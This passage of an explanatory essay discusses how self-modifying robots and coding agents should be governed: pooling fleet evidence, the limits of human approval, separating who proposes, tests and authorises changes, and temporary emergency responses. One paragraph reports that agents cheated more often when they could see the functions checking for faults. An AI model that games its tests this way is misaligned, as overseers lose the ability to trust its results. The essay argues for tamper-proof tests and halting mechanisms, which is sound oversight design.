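However, letting every robot adapt separately would make the fleet harder to evaluate. When robots run the same software, the company can pool their records, so evidence about a rare fault builds up quickly. After 3,000 robots have each changed themselves, the company may have 3,000 versions, and a clean record for one is little evidence about the others. The company could let robots propose changes separately but install only a few tested versions across the fleet.

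### The case for human approval

Unlike a person or company, a robot cannot explain a decision, lose a permit or pay compensation. When Waymo's Field Safety Committee approved the first school-bus correction, investigators at least knew who had made the decision and could ask for the evidence. If a robot changes itself, its operator may claim that nobody chose the new behaviour. The law could rule out this excuse by making a company responsible for every change its robots make to themselves, including those no person reviewed.

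Human approval can also reduce a conflict of interest. A machine that approves any change that raises its speed will not account for harm that speed doesn't measure. But companies have conflicts too. In the off-switch example, suppose the company gets the full benefit of 10 but bears only a quarter of the harm. The unreviewed change is then worth +4 to the company, although its overall value is −2. A reviewer employed by the company may feel pressure to approve it, so human approval is not necessarily independent.

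People may also notice effects that nobody thought to measure. A warehouse worker might see at once that a faster gait makes the robot's leg stick out into the aisle. But a person needs a clear view, enough time and some knowledge of the task, and can still be wrong, as Waymo's remote assistant was about the school bus in Austin. A reviewer who has approved 200 harmless changes may not read the 201st carefully. Companies could measure this by slipping in proposals with known faults and counting how many the reviewers approve.

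### Proposing, testing and authorising

The argument becomes easier to settle when we separate three jobs that people often combine under "the robot fixes itself".

| Experiment | Who or what proposes the change | How it is tested | Who or what authorises it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walking robot | The robot, from its map of gaits | The robot measures its speed | A stopping rule that engineers wrote |
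| Robot constitutions | A language model | Researchers compare its judgements with people's | People, who should review the rules before use |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | The coding agent | The system runs coding tasks | A fixed program that stores working versions |

Machines can propose changes with little risk, as long as somebody tests each change before it takes effect. They may find repairs that engineers would miss, and a bad suggestion wastes only the time needed to reject it.

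Testing can be largely automatic too, but the machine proposing the change should not be able to alter the tests or the records they depend on. Somebody else should keep test cases that the machine has no access to while it develops the change. Zhang and colleagues found that agents cheated more often when they could see the functions that checked for the fault. They suggest exploring designs in which one part of the system can halt the rest and the agent cannot modify that part.

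Authorising a change is different because it means deciding how much risk other people should bear. A person can make that decision for each change or approve a rule in advance, as the FDA does with its change control plans. A rule is easier to write for the walking robot, which picks from a finite map, than for an agent that can write any program. European machinery law takes a similar approach by confining self-evolving machines to a defined task and movement space.

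### Temporary responses and lasting changes

A robot can have more freedom in an emergency if its response is temporary. Engineers could approve a short list of responses in advance, such as slowing down, putting down a load or asking for help. Each should reduce the danger, end after a set time and leave a record. The robot could use one without asking, but would need permission to keep working in a new way afterwards.

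Even a brief automatic response can do serious harm, as it did when Cruise's car tried to pull over. Engineers therefore have to test these responses for cases where people are in places where the robot could hurt them, such as under it or within reach of its arm.

A six-legged inspection robot that loses a leg in a warehouse should first lower its body to the floor and warn the people nearby. If it is blocking an exit, it may need to move before a technician can arrive. It could then try new gaits at low speed, but only while its sensors detect nobody within three metres. Its permission to use these gaits would expire once it reached a safe place.

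A technician would then find out why the leg broke and check whether limping had damaged the other legs. The company might want to add the new gait to every robot of that design for future emergencies. Its engineers would first have to test the gait on several damaged robots with different loads and floors, and someone other than the robot would have to approve the update.
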